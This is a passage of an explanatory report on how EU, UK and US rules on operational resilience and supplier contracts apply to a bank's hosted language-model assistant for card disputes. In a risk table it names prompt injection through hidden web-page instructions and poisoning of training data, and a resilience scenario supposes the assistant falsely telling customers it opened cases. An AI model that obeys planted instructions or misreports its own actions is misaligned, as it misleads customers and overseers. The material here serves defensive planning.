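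DORA also requires enough capacity for peak volumes, so a firm using a hosted model needs a large enough quota from the host. BaFin notes that when a firm reaches a model through a programming interface, the provider usually backs up the model. The example bank can copy its own instructions, test cases and dispute rules, but restoring them won't restore the service if the model is unavailable. DORA requires checks and reconciliations after an outage to keep data accurate. The bank's checks should include a search for refunds that the assistant paid twice because it repeated an interrupted request.

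When a firm retires a system, it must follow its own procedure for secure removal and delete data it no longer needs. The example bank would cancel the assistant's access keys and its permission to pay refunds, and delete old conversations once the retention period ends. BaFin suggests archiving all model versions so that a firm can reproduce earlier results, but the bank normally cannot archive a hosted model. If a customer challenges a decision after the vendor has withdrawn the model, the bank has only its logs, so it must decide what to record before the model is withdrawn.

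### BaFin's case study

BaFin's guide ends with a case study of a financial firm that wants an LLM-based assistant to help staff draft texts, emails and presentations. The firm holds sensitive financial and customer data. BaFin presents all the measures in the case study as examples. The case study cites no DORA articles, so the last column below lists the articles that the guide's main chapters cite for similar controls.

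| Stage | Main risk | Measures BaFin suggests | Related articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining data | The assistant processes data nobody has cleared for it | Classify data by confidentiality; limit access by role; replace sensitive details with tokens | DORA 9; standard 11 and 21 |
| Developing and training | Someone plants false material in the training data or in the documents the model consults | Check both; keep earlier versions to return to; write tests for the specific use; have experts attack the system | Standard 16 and 17 |
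| Deploying | Attackers reach internal systems or steal information about the model | Isolate the assistant; require multi-factor login and company devices; encrypt connections; have data owners approve links to other systems | DORA 9; standard 13, 14 and 21 |
| Operating | Hidden instructions on a web page redirect the model; users see data they have no right to see | Monitor for unusual activity; restrict prompts; have people review security-critical answers | DORA 9 and 10; standard 12 |
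| Maintaining | Outdated or badly configured software leaves security gaps | Update automatically; rehearse attacks; commission outside audits; show model versions and responsibilities on a dashboard | Standard 10, 17 and 22 |
| Retiring | Old data and models leak or fall into the wrong hands | Delete data and past conversations; wipe storage; block former employees' accounts | Standard 8 and 11 |

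BaFin then compares three ways to host the assistant, leaving out costs. If the firm runs it on its own hardware, data stay inside the firm, but the firm needs scarce specialists and cannot add capacity without buying machines. If the firm runs it in its own closed-off area of a cloud, data stay within that area. The main risk is then dependence on the model's operator, unless the model is open source. BaFin suggests using models from several vendors, which takes more work to run and maintain. The third option is to run the assistant outside that area, which means data flow to the model's provider. The firm can respond by limiting uploads, filtering out confidential inputs or clearing only less sensitive data for use.

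The example bank's assistant probably fits the third arrangement, but the case study is less useful for a system that serves customers. The bank can't require customers to use company devices, and some users will be fraudsters. Nobody reviews small refunds before they go out. BaFin suggests restricting the use of language models in systems that support critical or important functions. The example bank could do this by letting the assistant open cases while a conventional program with fixed rules decides on refunds and pays them.

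### When the vendor changes the model

Automatic updates, which BaFin suggests for maintenance, are hard to reconcile with DORA's rules on change. A firm must record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify every change to its ICT systems. Article 17 of the standard also requires a fallback in case a change fails, and approvers who are independent of the people who request and implement the change. The vendor of a hosted model may make a change before the firm has tested or approved it.

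The rules work reasonably well when the bank chooses the model version. Moving from one named version to the next is then a change to the bank's own configuration, which it can test, approve and reverse. If the vendor changes the model without notice, the closest match is the emergency change procedure, which requires the firm to document, assess and approve a change after implementation. But a bank that handled every vendor update this way would have very little change control. BaFin therefore advises firms to assess the risks of retraining and structural changes to the model before signing a contract, even if the provider makes all of those changes. DORA also requires firms to have channels for informing the management body of material changes planned by technology suppliers.

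Version pinning means naming an exact model version in each request, instead of a general name that the vendor can redirect to its latest model. If the vendor offers pinning and honours it, the bank can choose when to change versions, within the period the vendor allows. Even with a pinned version, the host may change its safety filters or the software that runs the model, and the bank's own records change every day. Staying on an old version can also mean going without a fix for a known weakness.

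Pinning a model version cannot postpone its retirement either. The fallback that Article 17 requires exists only while the old version is available. If the example bank needs eight weeks to test the replacement and wants to be able to switch back for four weeks afterwards, it has to start testing at least twelve weeks before the retirement date.

A regression test checks whether a new version has made anything worse. The bank runs both versions on a fixed set of past disputes with known correct outcomes and compares the results. Detecting a small change takes many more cases than detecting a large one. Suppose the old version gets 3% of disputes wrong and the new one 4%, which means 16 more errors a day across the 1,600 disputes the assistant handles daily. The bank would need about 5,300 disputes for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance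 level, if the two samples were independent. Running both versions on the same disputes can reduce that number.

The bank could also release the new version gradually, but if it sent 5% of disputes to that version, collecting 5,300 disputes would take 66 days. Regression tests cover only the kinds of dispute the bank has included, so they could miss a new tendency to refuse messages that mention violence. Running a smaller set of fixed questions every day helps the bank detect unannounced changes, but it reliably catches only large ones.

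### Setting and testing an impact tolerance in the UK

DORA requires a firm's resilience strategy to analyse "the impact tolerance for ICT disruptions", and the UK regime centres on that tolerance. The Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/21, *Operational resilience* (2022), requires every tolerance to include a time limit, and firms may add a volume or value limit. Firms must assume that a disruption will happen and ignore its cause and probability, so a vendor's excellent record doesn't justify a looser tolerance. The tolerance also applies at peak times and whether or not the service relies on third parties.

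The FCA requires its own tolerance. A backlog of card disputes seldom threatens a bank's solvency but soon hurts customers who need the money, so the FCA tolerance is likely to be stricter. The PRA lets a firm work to the stricter tolerance if the firm can show that it has also considered and tested the PRA tolerance.

The example bank's UK subsidiary would identify dispute handling as an important business service and map the resources it depends on, including the assistant, its host, the card records and the telephone staff. Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that the subsidiary receives 500 disputes a day, a quarter of the group's total, with 400 coming through the assistant and 100 by telephone. Each employee spends six hours a day on disputes and takes 24 minutes per dispute, so can handle 15 a day. Seven employees normally cover the telephone cases. If the assistant stops,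 the subsidiary can move eight more from other work, and the 15 employees can together handle 225 disputes a day.

The subsidiary decides that capacity must not stay below 75% of normal for more than one day and that no more than 600 customers may wait at once. It then tests a five-day outage at the model host.

| End of day | Customers waiting, 15 staff throughout | Customers waiting, 28 staff from day two |
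|---|---|---|
| 1 | 275 | 275 |
| 2 | 550 | 355 |
| 3 | 825 | 435 |
| 4 | 1,100 | 515 |
| 5 | 1,375 | 595 |

With 15 staff, capacity is 45% of normal, so the subsidiary breaches its time limit after the first day and its volume limit on the third. Handling all 500 disputes every day would take 34 people. To stay within the tolerance, the subsidiary needs 28 from the second morning, 13 more than it can find. The EU and US businesses probably could not lend staff, because they would have lost the same assistant at the same time.

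A cheaper solution is for staff to record only the essentials of each dispute and investigate later. If recording took 10 minutes per customer, the original 15 staff could register 540 disputes a day. The investigations would still pile up, so this works only for a short outage.

The plan also depends on its assumptions about handling time and dispute volume. If employees are out of practice and need 30 minutes for a full dispute, even the larger team breaches the volume limit on the third day. If a wave of card fraud doubles the number of disputes, the original team of 15 leaves 775 customers waiting after one day. Switching off the assistant for a morning would reveal more than a tabletop exercise, because it would test whether staff still know the work and have the access they need.

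A severe but plausible scenario can occur without an outage. Suppose the assistant tells customers it has opened a case when it hasn't, and nobody notices for three days. By then 1,200 customers are affected, twice the limit, although the service has appeared available throughout. The test therefore has to include how long the bank takes to notice the failure.

The PRA recognises that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it, for example when a firm cannot be sure its data are sound. For the UK subsidiary, that choice depends partly on staffing. Suppose the assistant starts wrongly rejecting claims, and the subsidiary considers one wrongful rejection as bad as ten one-day delays. Stopping the assistant would make 275 customers wait on the first day, so it does less harm only if the assistant wrongly rejects claims in more than about 7% of its 400 disputes. With 28 trained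 people on standby, only 80 customers would wait, and the threshold falls to 2%, so the bank could switch off a faulty assistant sooner.

The PRA accepts that rapid technological change may prevent a firm from staying within a tolerance for now, since improving resilience takes time. But it expects prompt remedial action, so a bank that chose to put a new assistant into an important service could not rely on this reason for long.

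### What the US agencies expect

US banking rules cover a system's life cycle in less detail than the EU's. The closest binding text is the agencies' information security guidelines, which are part of their safety-and-soundness regulations. Under these guidelines, a bank must control access to customer information, monitor for intrusions, test its main controls and oversee its service providers. It must also ensure that changes to systems holding customer information are consistent with its security programme. These duties cover the example bank's assistant because it reads account records, but they would not cover a model update that made the answers worse without affecting security.

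Examiners also use a shared technology handbook, whose booklets on development and maintenance, operations, and business continuity cover inventories, change control, testing and recovery times. The booklets are guidance and do not create new legal duties.

The closest US counterpart to an impact tolerance is the "tolerance for disruption" in a 2020 interagency paper on sound practices for operational resilience. A bank sets this tolerance for its critical operations and tests it against severe but plausible scenarios. The paper brings together existing rules and guidance without adding requirements. It is addressed to banks with at least $250 billion in assets, or $100 billion if they meet certain other thresholds for size or complexity. The example bank's US subsidiary is almost certainly too small to be covered.

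When the agencies withdrew their old model-risk guidance in April 2026, they did not withdraw any of these texts. They had retired one older aid, their Cybersecurity Assessment Tool, in August 2025. US banks therefore still have guidance on keeping an LLM system secure and recoverable, but little on validating the model.

### The European letters of July 2026

European authorities sent two messages about AI that summer, both mostly about attackers. Buch (2026), who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, sent the first, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, on 7 July to the chief executives of the banks that the ECB supervises directly. She warned that AI models can find software flaws and produce working attacks at unprecedented speed, and called for an action plan from each bank by 31 October. The plans were to cover faster patching, better monitoring, protection of systems exposed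 to the internet, checks on suppliers, replacement of outdated technology and stronger recovery arrangements. To free up staff, the ECB postponed its annual IT risk questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027.

The European Supervisory Authorities' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks from frontier AI* (2026) followed on 31 July. It groups possible measures under prevention, detection and management. Its annex gives examples but states that they add no requirements. The three authorities had also begun questioning critical technology suppliers about the same risks.

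Two of the authorities' requests apply to a firm's own models. They call for continuously updated inventories of all IT assets, expressly including "AI/ML components". The inventories are mainly for defence, since a firm can't protect assets it doesn't know it has, but they also show which services depend on a model that is about to be retired. Both texts also call for firms to review their risk appetite, meaning the amount and kinds of risk they are willing to take. The review should cover risks from "the internal use of such models" and from indirect exposure to them.

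Neither text specifies what a limit on internal use should look like. The example bank's management body could cap the total refunds the assistant pays in a day, or the number of important services that depend on one vendor's model. Such limits would give staff a clear reason to stop an unapproved expansion.

Buch also says that a bank should assess the benefits and risks of its own AI before using it to find vulnerabilities, and should keep it under human oversight.

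Faster patching also creates a risk for LLM systems. The European Supervisory Authorities encourage automated patching of high-risk systems, with sufficient testing and a way to roll back. A bank can often check a patch to a web server in hours because the server should behave as before. But a new model version may behave differently in thousands of ordinary conversations, so the bank should not automatically put it through the same fast process.

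### Whether the answers are right

One objection to these rules is that they cover a system's availability and security but include little about whether its answers are correct. If the example bank's assistant is available 99.9% of the time and mishandles 3% of disputes, then out of 1,600 disputes a day, downtime affects fewer than two and errors affect 48.

BaFin's reading of DORA partly supports the objection because it leaves out hallucinations and most aspects of data quality. The UK requires firms to measure disruption by how long it lasts and suggests also measuring the volume and value of interrupted transactions, but a wrong answer doesn't interrupt anything.

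However, the EU texts are broader than this suggests. DORA requires systems to be reliable and to have enough capacity to "accurately process the data" a firm needs. The technical standard requires recovery plans for cases in which the quality of a critical function "deteriorates to an unacceptable level", even if the function is still running. It also lists harm to a firm's transactions and operations among the criteria for starting an incident response. If a new model version began rejecting one valid claim in five, the bank would struggle to argue that these provisions didn't apply because the assistant was still online.

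A steady, low error rate is harder to bring under the rules. A bank could argue that nothing has deteriorated and that its employees also make mistakes. The comparison with employees would be fair if the bank had measured their error rate. Consumer and payments law may give the customer a remedy, but it does not specify how the bank should test a model.

A bank must show that its system performs "as intended", but it largely decides for itself what that means. If it requires only that the assistant reply within three seconds, an assistant that rejects valid claims can pass. If it requires the assistant to reject fewer than 1% of valid claims, its tests before release have to measure accuracy, and its tests after each change and its alerts in operation should too. A supervisor could then check the results against the bank's limit, but DORA has no benchmark for whether 1% is low enough.

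## Contracting with a model vendor

A bank that rents a model needs its suppliers' cooperation to pin a version, trace an error through the host's logs or prepare for a retirement date, and the contract determines how much cooperation they owe. DORA requires the bank to check the supplier, assess the risks, agree certain clauses, record the contract in a register and monitor it, in that order. The example bank pays a host for another company's model, so it has to do all this for the host and also learn about the model's vendor, with which it may have no contract.

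### Before signing

Article 28 of the European Union's regulation requires a firm, before signing a contract, to decide whether the service supports a critical or important function, check that it meets any supervisory conditions for contracting, assess the risks (including concentration risk), investigate the supplier and look for conflicts of interest. An adviser who earns commission from a model host, for example, has a conflict when recommending that host's models. The firm must also tell its supervisor in good time about any planned contract for such a function, and when an existing function becomes critical or important.

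The example bank will find the model itself hardest to investigate. The host can describe its data centres, but only the vendor knows how it trained and tested the model. In *Frontier AI and DORA*, a note for technology suppliers, the law firm Goodwin expects banks to ask AI vendors how they govern the development and release of models, how their models fail, and how far they depend on subcontractors and cloud companies. The bank should get these answers before it signs, while it can still choose another supplier. BaFin suggests starting with the application's importance, the sensitivity of its data and its technical needs, and considering the risk that data leak to the cloud provider.

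### The clauses DORA requires

Article 30 requires the full contract, including the service levels, to be in one written document that the firm can keep. It lists nine elements for every ICT contract and six more for services that support critical or important functions.

| Applies to | The contract must cover | For the example bank's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Every ICT contract | The services, and whether the supplier may subcontract critical ones | The model and its version, the host's filters, the vendor's role |
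| | Locations of the service and data, with advance notice of changes | Where the host runs the model and where anyone keeps conversations |
| | Protection of data | Customers' messages and account details |
| | Access to data and their return if the supplier fails or the contract ends | Stored conversations and settings, in a usable format |
| | Service levels | Availability and response times |
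| | Help with incidents, free or at a price agreed in advance | Engineers and logs after a faulty batch of refunds |
| | Cooperation with supervisors | Answers to questions from the bank's supervisor |
| | Termination rights and notice periods | Enough time to test a replacement |
| | Conditions for joining the firm's security training | Which of the host's staff take part |
| Critical or important functions | Precise performance targets | Limits on delay and on rejected requests |
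| | Notice of developments that could affect the service | Planned retirement of the model |
| | Tested continuity plans and adequate security | A second region that can run the same model |
| | Cooperation in threat-led penetration tests, which imitate real attackers | Permission to attack the live assistant |
| | Monitoring, access, inspection and audit | Rights for the bank, its auditors and its supervisor |
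| | An exit strategy with a transition period | Continued service while the bank moves |

None of these clauses expressly mentions a change of model. The closest one requires the supplier to report developments that might materially affect its ability to meet the agreed service levels. If those levels cover only uptime, an update that doubles the refusal rate doesn't affect them, and the supplier can argue that it has nothing to report. The bank needs to add its own terms, such as a named model version, early access to its successor and a minimum notice period before the old version is retired. That period should be at least twelve weeks, which is the time the bank needs to test a replacement while keeping the old version as a fallback.

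Uptime is also a poor measure of capacity. A host can be available all day and still reject a third of the bank's requests in the busiest hour because the bank has used up its quota. BaFin notes that service levels for AI typically cover delay and computing capacity as well.

The audit clause is the strictest. It gives the firm, anyone the firm appoints and the supervisor "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit", and the supplier can't narrow these through its own policies. The parties may agree on other forms of assurance if an inspection would affect other customers' rights, which is likely on shared machines. Logs, test results and change records are more useful than a data centre visit, which would not explain why the assistant rejected a claim. BaFin mentions AI logs and training environments among the things that audit rights should cover.

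### A vendor behind the host

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* (2025) sets further rules that apply when the host uses a subcontractor for a service that supports a critical function. These rules have been in force since 22 July 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532 supplementing DORA* (2025).

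The bank first decides whether the host may subcontract. If it allows this, it must confirm that the host can identify every relevant subcontractor and that each one grants the bank and its supervisors the same access and inspection rights as the host does. The bank must also assess what would happen if a subcontractor failed, and have enough skilled staff of its own to monitor the risks.

The contract has to make the host responsible for its subcontractors' work and for keeping the service going if one of them fails to deliver. That is a lot to promise for a language model, because although the host can move the work to another data centre, it cannot find an identical replacement for a model the vendor has withdrawn.

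The host must tell the bank about material changes to its subcontracting early enough for the bank to assess them. It may make the changes only if the bank approves them or does not object within the notice period. The bank can include a right to terminate if the host proceeds over its objection, acts before the notice period ends or subcontracts something the contract does not allow. A new model version probably falls outside this procedure because the host is still using the same vendor, which gives the bank another reason to negotiate a separate clause on model changes.

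The Commission rejected a stricter earlier draft in January 2025 because its article on monitoring the subcontracting chain exceeded the powers DORA grants, according to Bauer Group's *RTS (EU) 2025/532*. Under the final text, firms are still expected to identify the chain and focus on the subcontractors whose disruption would impair the security or continuity of the service.

Whether a model vendor belongs in that chain is debatable. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, sells access to them directly and through Amazon's and Google's clouds. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* state that Amazon and Google host and manage these cloud versions and that, with one exception, Anthropic's technology gives it no access to what customers send. A host could therefore argue that it has only licensed the vendor's software, and that the vendor is no more a subcontractor than the maker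 of the host's database. But if the vendor's withdrawal would stop the assistant, the bank would struggle to explain to a supervisor why it had left the vendor out.

Anthropic may designate certain "Covered Models", for which it may keep customers' inputs and outputs and review them for safety, even when the customer buys through a cloud host. This overrides any promise not to retain data. Anthropic processes the data under an agreement with the customer, so a bank has a direct relationship with the vendor as well as an indirect one through the host. Under the March 2024 terms for Google's platform, by contrast, Anthropic could see usage data, such as volumes, but no customer content (Anthropic, 2024). A bank that checked its data locations in 2024 and later switched to a Covered Model would need to check them again.

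### What vendors and hosts publish

Model vendors' standard terms fall well short of Article 30. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply from the day the customer accepts them or first uses the service, and changes normally take effect 30 days after Anthropic posts them. OpenAI updated its business agreement on 1 December 2025, effective 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. The OpenAI entries below come from the previous version, dated May 2025.

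| Subject | DORA, for critical functions | Anthropic | OpenAI, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Unrestricted access, inspection and audit | No audit right in the main terms | Independent auditors' reports, at most once a year |
| Service levels | Precise targets | Service "as is", with no promise of uninterrupted use | Service matches its documentation in all material respects |
| Changes to the service | Notice of developments that could affect service levels | No notice period for retiring a model in the main terms | Notice if an update materially reduces functionality |
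| End of the contract | Transition period with continued service | Vendor may leave on 30 days' notice; access then stops | Ends for an uncured breach or insolvency; access stops at once, and deletion normally follows within 30 days |
| Suspension | No specific clause | Attacks, misuse, legal bars, materially higher costs or loss of a supplier | Legal duty, breach or a security emergency |

Vendors' time limits can be too short for a bank to respond. If Anthropic gave 30 days' notice and the example bank needed eight weeks to test a replacement, the bank would be without a tested model for at least 26 days. OpenAI's customers have five business days after a notice of reduced functionality to decide whether to terminate, which is too short for the bank to find out how much worse the service has become. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* shows the five-day limit still in place in August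 2026. Vendors also publish retirement dates in their technical documentation, but these protect a bank less than a contract clause does because the vendor can edit the page.

Suspension is a particular risk for a service open to the public. Anthropic may suspend a customer if "any User" breaks its usage policy, and the example bank's users include fraudsters. It may also suspend access if the law prohibits it from supplying the customer, if providing the service would become materially more expensive, or if one of its own suppliers cuts it off. It promises reasonable efforts to give written notice, but accepts no liability for the consequences. OpenAI promises to keep a suspension for a security emergency as narrow as it reasonably can, but it may act without warning. Its agreement also lets companies in the same group share an account. If the example bank's three businesses did so, all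 three could lose access because of a breach by one.

Both vendors leave the customer to judge whether answers are accurate. Anthropic also requires its customers to warn users not to rely on factual statements without checking them independently. Someone who asks the assistant whether it has opened her dispute can't easily check the answer, so the bank would do better to have its own software send the confirmation from the case system. Both agreements generally cap the vendor's liability at the fees paid over the previous twelve months.

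A bank can negotiate with a model vendor. Anthropic's terms allow amendments that both parties sign, and some suppliers offer DORA terms to all their financial customers. Microsoft's *DORA contract mapping* describes an addendum that covers material subcontractors, which Microsoft calls "Important Providers", and lets customers terminate if they object to a material change involving one. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models, so a bank that buys them through Microsoft should ask whether OpenAI counts as an Important Provider.

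Smaller AI companies publish such addenda too. The *DORA Addendum* from DeepL, a translation company, combines the main agreement, the data-protection terms and the addendum into a single contract, which helps meet the requirement for one document. The *DORA Addendum* from CodeRabbit, which makes code-review tools, includes a table that matches each required element to a clause. A bank's lawyers can compare either addendum with Article 30 in an afternoon, though neither proves that the company's service is resilient.

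A product aimed at banks may not come with such terms. In September 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for research and client materials (*Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services*, 2026). The next day, ConductAtlas (2026) recorded a new section in OpenAI's service terms with disclaimers and limitations for its financial offerings.

### Expectations in the UK and US

The main text for the UK subsidiary is SS2/21, the PRA's statement on outsourcing. The PRA expects a firm to carry out due diligence and notify the regulator before it signs a material outsourcing contract. The written agreement should cover many of the same subjects as Article 30, including audit rights, data security, subcontracting, continuity and termination. Firms may use pooled audits and independent certificates if they judge for themselves whether the evidence is good enough.

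SS2/21 also expects a firm to tell the PRA when a material outsourcing supplier refuses terms the firm needs to meet its obligations. The PRA can then see which suppliers refuse, but the firm still lacks the terms it needs. In December 2024 the PRA set out plans to collect notifications and a yearly register covering all material third-party arrangements, not only outsourcing.

The US agencies' 2023 guidance, which they proposed replacing in September 2026, covers supplier relationships from planning through due diligence, negotiation and monitoring to termination. It suggests, but does not require, contract terms on matters such as performance, audit, subcontractors and incident notice. Under the guidance, a bank that cannot get the terms it wants should work out which risks remain and whether it can accept them. If it can't, it should consider another supplier or doing the work itself.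 Banks may also get better terms by negotiating together.

The vendors' legal structures make it hard for the example bank to negotiate one contract to DORA's standard and use it everywhere. Anthropic contracts with EU and UK customers through an Irish company and with US customers through an American one. For its data-processing terms, OpenAI (2025) uses an Irish company for customers in the European Economic Area and Switzerland and an American one for everyone else, including UK customers. Addenda may also apply only in some jurisdictions. Microsoft's *Addendum Services Financiers au DORA* (2024) applies only if DORA covers the customer, and only as far as DORA requires. The bank's UK and US subsidiaries would have to ask for the same rights separately.

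### Whether small firms can get these terms

A small insurer that spends €20,000 a year on a model is unlikely to get the vendor to change its contract. DORA requires the insurer to obtain certain contract terms, but the vendor can refuse them unless another rule binds it. The law firm Goodwin advises suppliers to make sure that financial customers' requests for contract terms are proportionate, so the insurer can expect the vendor's lawyers to resist. Some suppliers may also want payment. ESMA, the EU's securities authority, lists a question about whether suppliers may charge a firm "merely for signing" a DORA addendum, but the authorities rejected the question without answering it.

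Firms can reduce the cost of auditing a vendor by pooling audits. If 30 firms split a €150,000 audit equally, each pays €5,000. DORA expressly mentions pools of auditors, and a 2024 technical standard on contracts for critical functions accepts pooled audits and certificates, although firms may not rely solely on certificates and suppliers' own reports over time. The vendor still has to let the pool's auditors in. A pooled audit also examines only the controls that all the customers share, so it would not find a fault in how one insurer's assistant uses the model.

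DORA also requires both sides to consider standard clauses that public authorities have developed for specific services, though a vendor can refuse to use them. Suppliers' own addenda are more common and spare a small firm most of the legal work, but the supplier chooses the wording and has an incentive to interpret DORA narrowly.

Buying through a large cloud host is probably the best option for most small firms, because the host may already offer terms written for financial customers. But the host's promises cover only its own service. Anthropic disclaims responsibility for the cloud platforms that carry its models, and a host can't promise to delay a model's retirement if it has no right to do so.

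DORA allows a microenterprise to agree to let an independent third party appointed by the supplier exercise its audit rights. This exception covers only firms with fewer than ten staff and no more than €2 million in turnover or assets, so an insurer with 40 employees does not qualify.

The objection is therefore right about the terms that matter most for a language model, such as long notice before the model is retired and a say over new versions. Standard addenda can provide many of the other terms. A firm that cannot get enough notice can still use the model for work it could do without, but it should not make a critical function depend on the model. The example bank is not much better placed, since its 2 million clients are few to a vendor that serves companies worldwide.

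### The register entry

After signing, the bank records the contract in its register of information. DORA requires a register for each firm and for the group, and the firm reports on new contracts at least once a year. A 2024 EU implementing regulation prescribes the format, with separate tables for contracts, suppliers, functions and supply chains, linked by reference numbers. The company that signed with the firm has rank 1, its subcontractors have rank 2, and so on down the chain.

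The main fields for the example bank's assistant might read as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Firm using the service | The EU bank |
| Direct supplier (rank 1) | The host's contracting company, with its official identification code |
| Type of service | Cloud platform |
| Function supported | Handling of card disputes; critical or important |
| Reasons | Legal deadlines for refunds; staff can handle 900 of 2,000 daily disputes |
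| Notice periods | Bank 30 days; host 180 days |
| Data | Stored in Ireland, processed in Ireland and Sweden; highly sensitive |
| Reliance on the service | Material |
| Subcontractor (rank 2) | The model vendor, supplying the host |
| Subcontractor (rank 2) | A company that rents specialised chips to the host |
| Ease of replacement | Highly complex |
| Last audit | Pooled audit, May 2026 |
| Exit plan | Yes |

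The prescribed list of service types has no category for AI models, so only the rank 2 rows distinguish the entry from any other cloud contract. Several ordinary mistakes would leave the vendor out of those rows.

The simplest way to leave a model vendor off the register is to record only the company that sends the invoice. A bank that already has a cloud contract may also start using a model offered under it without adding an entry, so the register lists only general computing even though the bank uses the model in an assistant that pays refunds. Rating the function as non-critical has a similar effect, because firms have to record subcontractors only for services that support critical or important functions.

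Longer chains are harder to trace. If the bank bought a finished dispute assistant from a software company, that company would have rank 1, the host rank 2 and the vendor rank 3. The software company might describe its product only as "AI-powered". Similarly, when the EU parent runs the assistant for another EU firm in the group, that firm records the parent at rank 1 and the vendor at rank 3.

Banks may also record the same vendor under different names. One may enter the vendor's Irish company, another its American parent and a third the name of the model. A supervisor counting how many banks depend on that vendor could then see three suppliers instead of one.

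A register entry can also go out of date without any change to the contract. On a host that offers many models, a developer can switch the assistant from one vendor to another by editing a line of configuration. The bank can keep the entry current by adding a register update to its release procedure for new models.

### Monitoring the contract

DORA requires a firm to decide in advance how often it will audit a supplier and what it will examine. When a supplier subcontracts a critical service, the firm must also periodically repeat much of its risk assessment, taking account of changes in its own business, in threats and in geopolitical risks.

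The bank should measure performance itself, because the host's availability reports are unlikely to show wrongful refusals. The bank can detect them by counting completed disputes, but the host has to fix the problem only if the contract sets a target for it.

A bank also has to check the vendor's terms for changes. ConductAtlas lists three changes to OpenAI's service terms between 2 June and 11 September 2026. It rated at least two of them as low in severity, but a change that attracts as little attention could alter where the vendor keeps data or when it may suspend a customer. If new terms take effect after 30 days, a bank that reviews its contracts once a year will usually find out too late to object.

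## Planning for the loss of a model vendor

A bank can lose a language model for a few hours because a server fails, or permanently because the vendor retires it or a government cuts off access. The bank has to plan for both, and a fallback that works for one may not help with the other.

### How often model services fail

Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, built a public registry of AI outages from January 2025 to October 2026, using vendors' status pages and engineering reports, archived web pages and news. Wu merged reports of the same failure. The figures below count disruptions that affected developers and lasted one to 24 hours. The averages are calculated from Wu's totals.

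| Vendor | Disruptions | Total hours | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 303 | 838 | 2.8 hours |
| OpenAI | 175 | 887 | 5.1 hours |
| xAI | 61 | 234 | 3.8 hours |
| Google | 37 | 218 | 5.9 hours |
| Mistral | 15 | 31 | 2.1 hours |

*An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) found the same contrast between Anthropic and OpenAI in earlier data on eight services. ChatGPT failed less often than Claude but took longer to recover.

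If none of Anthropic's disruptions overlapped, they would cover about 5% of the period. The vendors' own figures imply much less downtime. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure of 99.05% availability for the Claude programming interface over the 90 days to late April 2026, or about 20 hours of downtime. For the 90 days to early September, Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives 99.5% for the same interface and 99.94% for OpenAI's. The gap is probably because Wu counts the full length of a disruption even if it affected only one model or some requests. The vendors average across all models and customers, and they decide what goes on their status pages, as Nordic APIs' *API Reliability Report 2026* cautions.

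Users are reporting more problems with AI apps. Ookla, which tracks complaints about online services, counted days on which a service drew more than ten times its usual number of reports. According to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, four major AI apps had a combined six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. Growth in the number of users may explain part of the rise.

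The causes are harder to establish because 95% of vendors' status reports do not give one. Among the disruptions with a stated cause, Wu attributes 27% to an upstream cloud provider, 20% to new releases or configuration changes and 19% to overload. The mix of causes is different in data from inside a host. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) classifies 156 serious incidents at Microsoft from April to June 2025. About 60% came from the software that runs the models and about 20% from the underlying infrastructure. About 96% affected a single endpoint (an address through which customers reach a model), so moving requests to another endpoint at the same host may often be enough to restore service.

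*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft incidents from June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents at other cloud services. Engineers also took about 70% longer to contain the generative AI incidents. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so mature ones may do better.

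### Failures at several companies at once

On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services made a database service in its Northern Virginia region unreachable, and other Amazon services that relied on it failed too. Customers of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland were among those who had trouble using their banks. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* reports that numerous financial firms were affected and cites the outage as evidence of the UK sector's deep dependence on a few suppliers. A model host can fail in the same way. If the example bank had kept its card records in the failed region, a second model vendor would not have kept the assistant working.

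ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the morning of 3 September 2026, which Walker (2026) calls unusual in *Widespread AI outage underway*. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, reported an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", so the centre was also serving other companies. Public information does not establish a common cause. Notebookcheck found no official outage notice for Google's Gemini. It also found no entry in Microsoft's public cloud history to support the popular theory that a Microsoft region had failed.

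### Access that ended without a fault

Vendors retire models routinely. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 preview, released that February, from its programming interface in July. Developers had three months to switch to another model. The example bank, which needs twelve weeks to switch, would have had about a week to spare.

A vendor can also change whom it serves. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies that were more than 50% owned by businesses from places where it does not sell its models, such as China. The ban applied wherever the companies operated, so a Luxembourg bank majority-owned by a Chinese business would have lost access even if it had followed every rule on using the model.

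Two government actions against Anthropic in 2026 show how differently the loss of a model vendor can develop. In February, during a dispute over military uses of the company's models, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company and gave it six months to hand over its AI services to another provider. The formal notice was narrower. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to Anthropic's chief executive, it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts, and that the defence company Lockheed Martin expected little effect because it did not depend on a single model vendor.

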